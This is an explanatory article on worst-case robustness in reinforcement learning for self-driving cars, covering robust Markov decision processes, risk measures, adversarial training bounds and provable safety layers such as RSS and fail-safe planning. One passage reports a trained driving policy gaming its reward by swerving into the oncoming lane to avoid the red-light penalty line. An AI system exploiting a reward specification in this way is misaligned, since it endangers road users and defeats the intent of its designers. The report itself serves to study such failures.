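# Worst-case robustness in reinforcement learning for self-driving vehicles: obstacles, extreme weather and traffic interaction

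## How reinforcement learning trains a driver, and why averages hide danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for what followed, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. In driving, it trains a policy, which is a function that turns what a vehicle observes into steering, braking and acceleration. Training normally aims to maximize the policy's average score. Worst-case robustness is stricter because it requires acceptable performance under every condition in a stated set, which might include an icy bend, a flooded road, a mattress in the lane or a driver who swerves across three lanes. A policy can have an excellent average score and still fail in one of those conditions nearly every time.

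### The parts of a driving system

Engineers usually divide driving into four tasks. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, lanes and signals. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

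Early self-driving systems used separate modules for separate jobs, such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An end-to-end network instead turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. In Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026), Urtasun, who founded the self-driving truck company Waabi, criticizes both approaches, arguing that nobody can write rules for everything a vehicle must do and that a black-box network produces an action without explicit reasoning. Waymo's design falls between these approaches. According to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its large model train together but still produce explicit objects and road maps, and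 a separate layer on board the car checks each path the model generates.

Reinforcement learning is used mostly for planning. In many research simulators, the policy receives the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, as if from a flawless perception system, and outputs steering and acceleration. One learned function thus handles prediction, planning and much of control. In an end-to-end system, the same training can adjust the whole network, including perception. The distinction matters when reading crash reports, because a car developed with reinforcement learning may still fail in a part that wasn't trained with it.

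### One driving task in detail

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. They hope to eventually run the policies on a real car there. Their set-up illustrates the basic terms.

The state is the full situation at one instant, including every vehicle, pedestrian and traffic light, and the grip under each tyre. The policy receives only part of the state, called an observation. Here the observation contains the 63 nearest objects and 200 nearest pieces of road within 100 metres, and the speed, size and next waypoints of the ego vehicle (the one that the policy controls). The policy chooses an action ten times a second, pairing one of 13 steering angles with one of seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s². Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 to the policy's reward, and waypoints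 lie about five seconds apart. Hitting a vehicle or the road's edge reduces the reward, more at higher speed, and so does crossing a red light. Harsh braking or cornering reduces it slightly at every step.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a drive, usually with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty ten seconds ahead counts for about 37% of its full value. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the drives the policy might produce.

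Sisask and colleagues use a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to find such a policy. It runs the current policy in thousands of simulated scenes at once, while a second part of the network estimates the return to expect from each situation. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the estimate and less likely if it turns out worse. It also limits the size of each update so that one lucky batch of drives doesn't undo what the policy has already learned.

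Programmers have to choose how heavily to penalise a crash. At the highest setting that Sisask and colleagues use, hitting another vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) carries a penalty of 2.5, which cancels the reward for ten waypoints, or about fifty seconds of ordinary progress. A collision at that setting also ends the drive, so the policy loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. Training optimises the reward exactly as the programmers wrote it. The researchers' simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, so a car that crosses on red in the wrong lane receives no red-light penalty. When they inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies, they found that in about 16% of them the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven round the end of the line.

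### Learning from humans, and learning in simulators

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation learning, which trains a network on recordings of human drivers until its output in a given scene matches what the human did. Nobody has to write a reward, and the network also learns the unwritten customs of traffic from the data. But careful drivers seldom crash or nearly crash, so the recordings contain few examples to copy once the network's small errors have put the car in a situation the human drivers never encountered. With reinforcement learning, a policy learns from the consequences of its own mistakes, but it has no human example to guide it on anything the reward leaves out. The two methods work well together, and developers commonly train a policy on human driving first and then refine it with reinforcement learning.

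Mistakes are also why training happens mostly in simulators. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives safety and cost as the two motives. Another is the amount of practice simulators allow. One of the Tartu policies went through 630 years' worth of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes one exception, an early demonstration by the British company Wayve in which a car learned to drive in a day on camera footage, with a safety driver correcting it now and then.

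Replaying recorded traffic is not enough for this kind of training. If the ego vehicle brakes, the recorded car behind continues as recorded and drives through it. Waymo therefore stresses closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles react to the ego vehicle. Recordings also contain too few rare events, so Waymo (2026) presented a model that generates artificial camera and lidar data and lets engineers change a scene with a text prompt.

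Researchers call the difference between a simulator and the real world the reality gap. Sisask and colleagues ran into it early on, when their simulated cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could hold. They added a limit on grip, giving each vehicle a random friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 and hiding the value from the policy, so that a car entering a turn too fast would run wide. They also varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, by up to 10% either way. Without that variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more realistic simulator with different vehicle dynamics. Varying a simulator's properties in this way is called domain randomisation, and researchers hope the real values fall inside the range.

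### What developers have disclosed

Several companies say they use reinforcement learning for vehicles on public roads. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that it trains its driver this way in simulation, with rewards and penalties, and added in August 2026 that its onboard checking layer also draws on the technique. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that requires a human to keep watching the road. Its June 2026 notes, which appear in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. Tesla attributes better handling of small animals to harder training examples and extra rewards for "proactive safety". Electrek (2025) reported that the carmaker Rivian planned to use group-relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that scores several attempts at the same situation against one another. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, describes a framework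 based on self-play, in which simulated road users learn among copies of themselves. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, called the idea "fully productized", according to TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

These statements show little more than that the method is in use. Neither Waymo's two posts nor Tesla's notes give the reward function, so an outsider cannot tell how heavily a crash is penalized relative to a minute's delay. They also don't name the algorithm or compare the same car with and without reinforcement learning. Tesla's claims of improvement are also hard to use as evidence. In November 2026 it advertised "25x better handling of safety critical cases" for version 15, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the company had defined neither a critical intervention nor the baseline. Tesla credited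 the improvement to a new vision encoder, which is part of the perception system.

### The bend

Suppose a car can take a bend fast or slowly. Taking it slowly always earns a reward of 7. Taking it fast earns 10 if the tyres hold and −1,000 if the car slides, and the probability of a slide is known to be 0.1%. The average reward for going fast is then 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, which is higher than 7. Training that works correctly will therefore produce a policy that takes the bend fast every time and crashes about once in a thousand bends. A fleet that takes ten thousand such bends a day would have about ten crashes a day.

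A larger penalty for sliding can make the car more cautious. In this example, driving slowly would have the higher average reward if the penalty exceeded 2,990, or if the penalty stayed the same and the probability of a slide exceeded about 0.3%. Tesla's extra safety rewards are presumably an adjustment of this sort. Using averages can be reasonable, since any moving car carries some risk. But a penalty that favours caution at one probability favours speed at a lower one, and a penalty large enough to cover every case may produce a car that crawls round dry bends and never joins a motorway. Calculating the average also requires the probability of a slide, which is seldom known on real roads. The theory of worst-case optimisation starts from that difficulty.

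The average also hides how the 0.1% risk of a slide is spread across bends. Every bend might carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slide, or one bend in a thousand might be icy and the car might slide on it every time. The average is 8.99 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the policy in the second case always fails on ice. If the sensors could detect the ice, a policy that slowed down only there would average 9.997, so even training that only maximised the average would favour it. The car has to be able to distinguish icy bends from the others, and it has to meet enough icy ones in training to learn the difference. After 500 fast runs at a slide rate of 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that the car has not slid once, and it would then estimate the value of going fast at 10 instead of 8.99.

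### Obstacles, weather and other road users

Besides ice, a car may meet obstacles such as debris, an animal, a load hanging off a lorry or a closed freeway lane. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* mentions two Waymo recalls in which closed freeway lanes were among the problems. Most obstacles do not respond to the car, so the difficulty is recognising them in time and knowing what they mean. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane, where a sensible driver would still turn round or take another route.

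Rain and fog degrade the sensor data, while water, snow and ice on the road change how the car responds to the policy's commands. Braking from 50 km/h takes about 14 metres on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7 and about 98 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1, not counting reaction time, so a box in the road that the car could stop for on dry asphalt may be unavoidable on ice.

Other road users differ from obstacles and weather because they react. Whether a gap in traffic is safe depends on how the driver behind it responds when the ego vehicle starts to move, and that driver is also trying to predict what the ego vehicle will do. A policy trained among polite simulated drivers may respond badly to an impatient one.

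Schott and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the environment, such as noise or altered dynamics, from attacks designed to mislead a network. Ice may be rare, but it forms regardless of the policy's weaknesses, so it makes sense to ask how often it occurs. That question doesn't help with an attacker, who picks the moment and the disturbance that do the most harm. In one standard definition, an attack on a sensor reading x is the altered reading x′ that changes the network's output the most while staying within a distance ε of x, called the perturbation budget. Hardly any dangerous traffic is hostile in this sense. A driver who cuts across three lanes to reach an exit doesn't want to crash. Researchers still train policies against an adversary, a model that searches for disturbances or manoeuvres that make the policy fail, because searching finds failures faster than waiting for them. A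 failure found this way shows that the policy can fail, but not how often it would.

The budget ε also sets the limits of the worst-case claim. Every such claim needs an uncertainty set, the stated range of conditions or behaviours over which the worst case is taken. The friction range that Sisask and colleagues chose is an example. On a flat bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car loses its grip at a speed of √(μgr), where μ is the friction coefficient, g is gravity and r is the radius. At a friction coefficient of 0.7, the bottom of their range, that speed is about 67 km/h, and a policy that stays below it holds the road throughout the set. On ice the limit is about 25 km/h, and the same policy would slide off without contradicting the claim, because ice is outside the set. If the set were widened to include ice, a policy that cannot detect ice would have to take the bend at 25 km/h even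 when it is dry.

If the set of cases a policy must handle includes anything that could happen, training has no useful target. In the CARLA tests, one of the Tartu policies hit a pedestrian once, when the simulator placed a person on the road close in front of the car, with very little time to react. No car moving at the speed of traffic can rule out every case like that, so a careful policy and a reckless one would both fail against an unlimited set.

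## Theory: optimising for the worst case

The bend example has so far assumed a known slide probability of 0.1%. On a real road, engineers might know only that the probability is between 0.1% and 2%. Going fast earns 10 for a clean run and −1,000 for a slide, so if the slide probability is p, the average reward is 10 − 1,010p. That is 8.99 when p is 0.1% and −10.2 when p is 2%. Going slowly always earns 7, assuming a slow car never slides. A policy that maximises its lowest average reward over the range therefore goes slowly.

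This choice depends only on the top of the range. Slow is the better worst-case choice if the top is above the break-even point of about 0.3%. On each bend, the slow car is 1.99 worse off if the true probability is 0.1% and 17.2 better off if it is 2%.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes building the range from data, using confidence intervals around observed frequencies, so that it narrows as observations accumulate. After 500 fast runs without a slide, a standard 95% confidence limit still allows a slide rate of up to 0.6%. At that rate, going fast is worth only about 4, so the car should keep going slowly. The car would need about 1,000 such runs before the limit fell below 0.3%.

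### The robust Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task like driving. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r for each move between states, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to determine those chances, whatever happened earlier. The value V(s) of a state is the highest average return that any policy can get from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

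V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action could lead to.

In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published papers that replaced the single P with an uncertainty set of possible ones. The result is a robust Markov decision process, in which the aim is to find the policy whose average return is highest under the least favourable P in the set. Mathematicians treat this as a game against an opponent they call nature. The policy maximises and nature minimises. If nature can choose separately for every state and action, from a set U(s,a), the Bellman equation gains a second step:

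V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s,a) of Σ P(s′) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The bend is the smallest possible case, with one state, two actions and no later steps. For "fast", the worst case is a slide probability of 2%, because that makes the sum smallest.

The "worst case" here means the least favourable probabilities. The return is still an average over drives under those probabilities, so a robust policy can still crash on an unlucky drive.

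A computer can solve the robust equation by starting with any guess for V, calculating the right-hand side for every state, using the results as the next guess and repeating. As *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains, this works because the robust equation is a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. With γ at 0.99, 69 rounds are enough to halve the error. There is also an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the car needs no memory of the drive. But each round requires a search through the uncertainty set for every state and action, which can take too long to be practical.

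### Rectangularity

The robust equation assumes that nature's choice in one place doesn't restrict its choice anywhere else. Researchers call an uncertainty set with this property rectangular. For example, two bends might each have a slide probability between 0.1% and 2%. If the probabilities can vary independently, the possible pairs fill a square on a graph. If they must be equal because the same rain fell on both bends, the possible pairs form only the square's diagonal, and the set isn't rectangular. An (s,a)-rectangular set lets nature choose separately for every state and action, as in the equation above. An s-rectangular set lets it choose separately for every state but can link the outcomes of different actions in the same state.

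Rectangular sets can include combinations that never occur. Suppose a road has two exposed bends. A west wind adds a penalty of 10 at the first bend and none at the second, and an east wind does the reverse. If the wind blows one way all day, the total penalty is 10 whichever way it blows. A rectangular set also allows a west wind at the first bend and an east wind at the second, for a total penalty of 20. If a detour has a penalty of 15, the robust policy will take it, although the penalty on the direct road never exceeds 10.

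Without rectangularity, the model can be more realistic but the problem becomes much harder. Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that even finding the worst case of one fixed policy may be strongly NP-hard. No known method solves problems of that class in a manageable time as they grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the best policy is also strongly NP-hard in general, even for convex sets (those with no gaps or dents), according to *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). In the wind example, nature's best choice at the first bend depends on its effect at the second, so a computer can't work out the minimum one state at a time. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the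 loss of the contraction that the repeated calculation relies on.

With general sets, a policy with memory can also do better than one without. In one example from Grand-Clément's notes, put here in driving terms, a car keeps returning to a fork where one road leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. The uncertainty set has two members, one in which the left road always leads to the reward and one in which the right road always does. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at every visit, which gives a worst-case return of about 24.9 at a discount factor of 0.99. A policy that tosses a coin only on the first visit, sees where the road leads and takes the rewarding road from then on gets about 49.3.

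Grip on a wet day changes slowly, so a slight slip on one bend gives the car information about the next. Under a rectangular model that information is worthless, because the model lets grip vary independently at each bend. Schott and colleagues point to recurrent networks as a practical alternative, since these process a sequence of observations and can therefore detect that the dynamics have changed.

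The best policy can also depend on where the car starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one unknown number governs two states, and its worst value for one is the best for the other. The car should always take the same action in the second state if it is certain to start there, but should choose between two actions at random if it might start in either. Neither ordinary nor (s,a)-rectangular Markov decision processes ever require random choices.

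Engineers can't easily get the benefits of both rectangular and non-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément's 2024 paper proves that if the usual step-by-step calculation can solve a non-rectangular model, some rectangular set gives the same answers. A model that actually links the bends to each other needs another method.

### How a wide set produces a car that will not move

The example has so far assumed that the slow car never slides. Suppose the engineers are less sure of this and allow that the slow car, like the fast one, may slide up to 2% of the time. In the worst case, going slowly is then worth 0.98 × 7 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −13.1, going fast is worth −10.2, and stopping before the bend is worth 0, so the robust policy is to stop. The same is true for any upper limit above about 1%, because going slowly and going fast then both have negative worst-case values.

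Stopping is the best choice for this uncertainty set, but the set is badly chosen because it gives a slow car the same worst-case slide probability as a fast one. Slowing down therefore brings no protection and only loses reward. If the engineers used their knowledge of tyres to limit the slow car's slide probability to 0.2%, going slowly would be worth about 5 in the worst case and the car would move again. The example also makes stopping look better than it should by giving it no penalty. Another vehicle might hit a car standing in a live lane, and once the set includes that possibility, no action may be safe.

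In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) also warn that searching over arbitrary dynamics in training "can only result in non-performing system", and they restrict the search to dynamics within a distance ε of a reference simulator. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, multiplies how much probability moves by how far it moves, so ε limits both small constant errors and rare large ones. In the simplest form of this distance, a model that places the car 10 cm off its predicted position every time is as far from the reference as one that places it 10 metres off in 1% of cases.

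The researchers also found that they had to restrict more than distance. When they let a neural network represent the dynamics, the search for a worst case produced impossible physics. In a standard test where a cart balances a pole, the pole's angle changed without a change in its angular velocity. So they went back to varying a simulator's physical parameters, which keeps every member of the set at least mechanically possible.

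Someone still has to choose ε, because the equations can be solved for a cautious or a reckless value and don't show which roads the car will encounter. Confidence intervals help where data exist, but data on rare conditions are scarce, so the intervals are wide and the resulting policy is overly cautious.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Robust optimisation protects against wrong probabilities. Conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance, accounts for bad outcomes that an average hides even when the probabilities are right. At level α, it is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 100%, it equals the ordinary average, and as α shrinks, it approaches the return of the worst outcome.

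With the bend's original slide probability of 0.1% and α set at 1%, the worst 1% of 1,000 fast runs are ten runs, typically one slide and nine clean passes. Their average is (−1,000 + 9 × 10) / 10 = −91. Every slow run scores 7, so the worst 1% also average 7, far better than the fast runs. Going fast would score higher only if α were above about 34%, but the average would then include so many clean runs that it would no longer measure disasters well.

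An ordinary average would also give −91 if the slide probability were 10%, a hundred times the real one. In general, conditional value at risk at level α equals the worst average over all probability distributions that make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it really is, so it is a robust problem with a particular uncertainty set. Conversely, the robust calculation for the bend used a range that runs up to 2%, which allows slides to be twenty times as likely as 0.1%. Conditional value at risk at 5% gives the same result, −10.2. Grand-Clément includes risk-averse decision processes among the models he connects to robust ones.

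But the uncertainty sets behind conditional value at risk exclude any outcome that never occurs in the simulator, because scaling up a probability of zero still gives zero, whatever the value of α. If the simulated road has no ice, the worst 1% of fast runs average 10, and optimising the measure leads the car to drive fast. Engineers who define an uncertainty set themselves can include ice without estimating how common it is, whereas conditional value at risk requires at least a rough probability.

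The result also depends on whether the worst 1% is taken over single bends or whole drives. On a road with ten such bends, a car that takes all of them fast will slide on about 1% of its drives. Nearly every drive in the worst 1% then contains a crash, compared with only a tenth of the worst 1% of single bends. Measuring risk over whole drives is closer to what passengers care about, but this risk is harder to optimise. Whether a drive belongs to the worst 1% depends on its total return, so the policy may have to keep track of how the drive has gone so far.

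### Four places where uncertainty enters

The bend example has one uncertain number, but for a car in traffic the uncertainty can lie in how the vehicle moves, what the policy observes, how the vehicle carries out its commands or what other road users do.

The robust Markov decision process is well suited to vehicle dynamics because friction, load and tyre wear all change P, the probability that a given action leads to a given next state. Abdullah and colleagues treat these factors as adjustable simulator settings. An inner search looks for the settings within the allowed distance that most reduce the policy's return, and an outer step then improves the policy under those settings.

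Wrong observations leave the road as it is and change only what the policy receives. Liang, Sun and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), give the example of a car whose camera image or GPS signal an attacker has altered. For a fixed policy, they calculate the value Q(s,a) of taking action a in state s under the worst such errors:

Q(s,a) = average over s′ of [r(s,a) + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′,a′)]

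A(s′) contains every action that the policy would choose for some observation within ε of the true one. If a change of that size can make an icy bend look merely wet, "fast" belongs to A for that bend, and the calculation values the bend as if the car took it fast on ice, even if the policy normally slows down there. Unlike a set of friction values, A depends on the policy. A policy can shrink the set by reacting less to small changes in its input, or limit the harm by avoiding places where a wrong action would be disastrous.

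Finding A exactly is difficult for a large network. Liang and colleagues instead calculate upper and lower limits on the network's output, layer by layer, which gives a set that contains A and perhaps some extra actions. In theory, the estimated value may therefore be too low but not too high. The common alternative is to train an attacker by reinforcement learning, but if the attacker misses the worst attack, the policy looks safer than it is.

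Uncertainty in executed actions means the vehicle does something slightly different from what the policy commanded. In the Tartu simulator, the hardest available braking is 4 m/s², and each car's response varies by up to 10%. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes exactly as commanded stops in 24.1 metres. One that brakes 10% too weakly needs 26.8 metres, so it would hit an obstacle that it was meant to stop two metres short of. This is mathematically the easiest of the four, since an action with an uncertain effect can be written as an uncertain P.

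Other road users are the hardest to plan for, partly because of their number. Each car in the Tartu simulator has 91 possible actions, so two other cars have 8,281 joint actions at every step, and six have about 568 billion. The number of states grows in the same way. If 1,000 combinations of position and speed could describe one car, six cars would need 10¹⁸. If each driver also has one of three temperaments, six drivers have 729 combinations, and the ego vehicle can only infer which one it faces by watching them.

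No computer can work through a table of that size. Researchers instead use neural networks to estimate the values and search only some of the possible behaviours, so they lose the guarantees. Grand-Clément's notes cover finite sets of states and actions, and mostly problems small enough to write down. Abdullah and colleagues criticise such derivations as "only loosely related to implementation" once states and actions are continuous, as they are in driving.

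Taking the minimum over joint actions also treats the six drivers as a team trying to make the ego vehicle fail. If each driver independently had a 1% chance of cutting in at a given moment, all six would do so at once about one time in a trillion. The robust calculation gives that case as much influence as any other case in the set. Combining the four kinds of uncertainty makes this worse, because a set that allows ice, a faulty camera, weak brakes and six hostile drivers at once is wide enough to stop the car again.

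### A bound on performance in real traffic

One way to keep other drivers plausible is to penalise an adversary for departing from recorded traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which trains a policy against such an adversary. In its theory, the adversary may choose any distribution of traffic, but incurs a penalty of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from a reference model. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant τ sets the balance between the average and the worst case.

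In the bend example, with a slide probability of 0.1%, going fast is worth 8.3 at τ = 1,000, 6.7 at τ = 500 and −313 at τ = 100, so the choice between fast and slow flips a little above τ = 500. The researchers prove that repeated calculation converges for this softened game if every optimisation is exact. In training, however, they use approximations and leave the penalty out of the driving policy's reward.

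A second theorem (Theorem 3.2) concerns what happens outside the simulator. It gives a lower bound on a policy's average return in real traffic:

J(real) ≥ J(adversarial) − [γ × V_max × √2 / (1 − γ)] × √D

J(adversarial) is the average return against the adversary, V_max is the largest value a state can have, and D is the average divergence between the adversary's traffic and the reference model's. If the policy does well against an adversary that stays close to ordinary traffic, it should also do well in ordinary traffic.

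The bound is useful only if its penalty is small. With illustrative values of 0.99 for the discount factor, 50 for V_max and 0.01 for D, the penalty is about 700. Policies trained with ADV-0 earned average returns near 45 in hostile traffic, so the theorem would guarantee a real return of at least −655. The proof already assumes that all values lie between −V_max and V_max, so the return could not be below −50 anyway.

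A divergence of 0.01 isn't large, either. An adversary reaches it by raising the frequency of a single event from 0.1% to about 0.8%. Reducing the penalty to 45 would require a D of about 0.00004, and the adversary could then raise the event's frequency only to 0.13%. Such an adversary would hardly be worth training against. The bound is loose because the proof assumes that the difference in traffic does the greatest possible damage at every step, and then adds up that damage over an effective horizon of 100 steps.

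The same appendix contains a "worst-case safety certificate", which limits the total discounted cost of events such as collisions. If each step can cost at most 1, that total can never exceed 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. With D at 0.01, the certificate allows about 1,400 more than the cost measured in training, so it adds no constraint in this case. The researchers fairly describe their training method as a practical stand-in for improving the lower bound. The formula gives a reason to keep the adversary realistic, but evidence that ADV-0 makes a policy safer has to come from its experiments.

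Both theorems also assume that the reference model closely approximates real traffic. The proof substitutes the model for real traffic on the grounds that the model was trained on a large set of recorded drives. The researchers make a related assumption that real events stay within the model's plausible range. They call this "a strong assumption" and limit the guarantee to such events. Any mismatch between the model and reality would need a separate penalty. With the same illustrative numbers, the proof's method would subtract another 99 if 1% of the probability were misplaced.

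Such a mismatch is most likely in rare events, because recorded drives contain so few of them. The proof also excludes some rare events by assuming that the policy's action and the other vehicles' paths fully determine the next state. It therefore covers only uncertainty from traffic, and the bound does not apply to an unexpectedly icy road, however small D is.

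## Proofs: safety rules placed around a learned driver

A bound like the one for ADV-0 has to cover the learned policy, which is very hard to analyse because it is a large neural network. Engineers can instead leave the policy unproven and add a much smaller program that checks each decision and can overrule it. If that program is correct and its assumptions hold, the car avoids collisions whatever the network computes.

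*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one such arrangement, the simplex architecture. An advanced controller, here the learned policy, normally drives. A baseline controller can make only a simple response, such as braking. A decision module keeps checking a safety condition, gives control to the baseline controller when the condition fails, and returns control to the policy once the condition holds again with some margin. The proof has to show that the simple response avoids a collision if it starts while the condition still holds. The proof doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so engineers can retrain the policy without redoing the proof. In some hybrid systems, a rule-based planner also does part of the normal driving.

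### A minimum following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of such conditions and responses from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five rules of careful driving. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is limited, and it should avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. The researchers turn each rule into mathematics. For the first, the minimum distance between a rear car and a front car is:

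d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car will brake at a rate of at least b_r, and the front car at a rate of at most b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. A negative result counts as zero.

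Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second reaction time. It covers 10.25 metres before braking and reaches 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 36.75 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one uses induction. While the gap is larger than d, the policy can choose any action. Once the gap falls to d, the rear car has its reaction time and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this response, so the car reaches the next safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies again.

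A car in traffic applies the rule to each neighbouring vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit. For six vehicles, this takes six calculations instead of a search through 568 billion joint actions. The method works only because the rules never require the car to brake for one neighbour and accelerate for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that requiring a car to speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind could create that contradiction.

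The formula in this proof compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough if the front car has the stronger brakes. This condition is easy to overlook. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that a rear car with better brakes could hit the front car while both are still moving. If the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a distance of zero, but the rear car would gain about 1.9 metres on the front car before their speeds matched. The study, which Mobileye's owner Intel supported, added a second equation for such cases.

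### What happens on ice

If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², its braking distance rises from 36.75 to 220.5 metres. With the front car still on dry road, the minimum distance becomes about 206 metres. If both cars were on ice and limited to 1 m/s², the minimum distance would be only about 31 metres, because the front car would also need a long distance to stop. Most of the 206 metres therefore comes from the difference in grip. Koopman and colleagues describe how two cars on the same snowy road can have different grip, when the front car brakes in cleared wheel tracks and the rear car is slightly to the side with its tyres on ice.

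Suppose the rear car is following at the correct dry-road distance of 22 metres and reaches ice just as the front car brakes. If it was accelerating during the reaction time, it hits the front car after about 2.3 seconds, at a closing speed of about 64 km/h. The safety layer orders the car to brake at the right moment, but the proof fails because it assumes braking of at least 6 m/s² and the tyres can supply only 1 m/s². Koopman and colleagues list other events that break the same assumption, including a cargo spill and a splash of water on the brakes.

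Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that engineers can use different braking values for wet, icy and snowy roads. This helps if the car detects the surface before it needs to brake. Always assuming ice would be safer but hardly practical. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a following distance of about 695 metres if the rear car may be on ice and the front car has good grip, compared with about 40 metres if both have good grip.

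The researchers propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or a hill with patches of ice, and proving a safe following distance for the worst case in each. A separate program would estimate which region the car is in and could switch regions early, for example when the car approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. This would let the car follow other vehicles more closely in good conditions. But the guarantee would depend on the program choosing the right region, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach doesn't remove the uncertainty.

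### Keeping an escape available

A following-distance rule covers one kind of conflict. Reachable-set planning covers more by calculating everywhere other road users could go. Pek and Althoff built a version that runs on a real car, described in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

Their program starts with the self-driving car's intended path, which could come from a neural network. It then works out every position that each nearby road user could legally occupy at each moment over the next few seconds. These areas grow quickly. Another car travelling at 50 km/h that may hold its speed or brake at up to 5 m/s² could be anywhere from 19 to 49 metres further on after 3.5 seconds. Other drivers could often block the intended path with a legal move, so the program finds the last moment at which the self-driving car could still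 escape. From that point, it plans an emergency manoeuvre, by braking or swerving, that stays clear of all the occupied areas and ends in a state that can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

The car may drive only the safe first part of the intended path, and only when that part has been verified together with the emergency manoeuvre that follows it. Meanwhile, the program uses new sensor data to look for another verified combination. If the search fails, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre it already has. The car begins at a standstill, so by induction it always has a verified fallback.

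Pek and Althoff tested this on a BMW 7 Series in 127 driving experiments. In one test, they replaced the normal planner with a "malicious" one that chose random speeds and steered from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy car, and the safety program stopped it just in front of the dummy. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on the quality of the policy it supervises. In other tests, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder when a simulated vehicle cut in and braked, and into the next lane when a simulated pedestrian stepped out.

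The emergency manoeuvres, however, depend on grip. The hardest swerve reached a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of about 0.5. The planner's settings allowed up to 8 m/s², while ice allows only about 1 m/s². Changing the settings for ice would make the car start its escape earlier, but the car would again have to detect the ice first.

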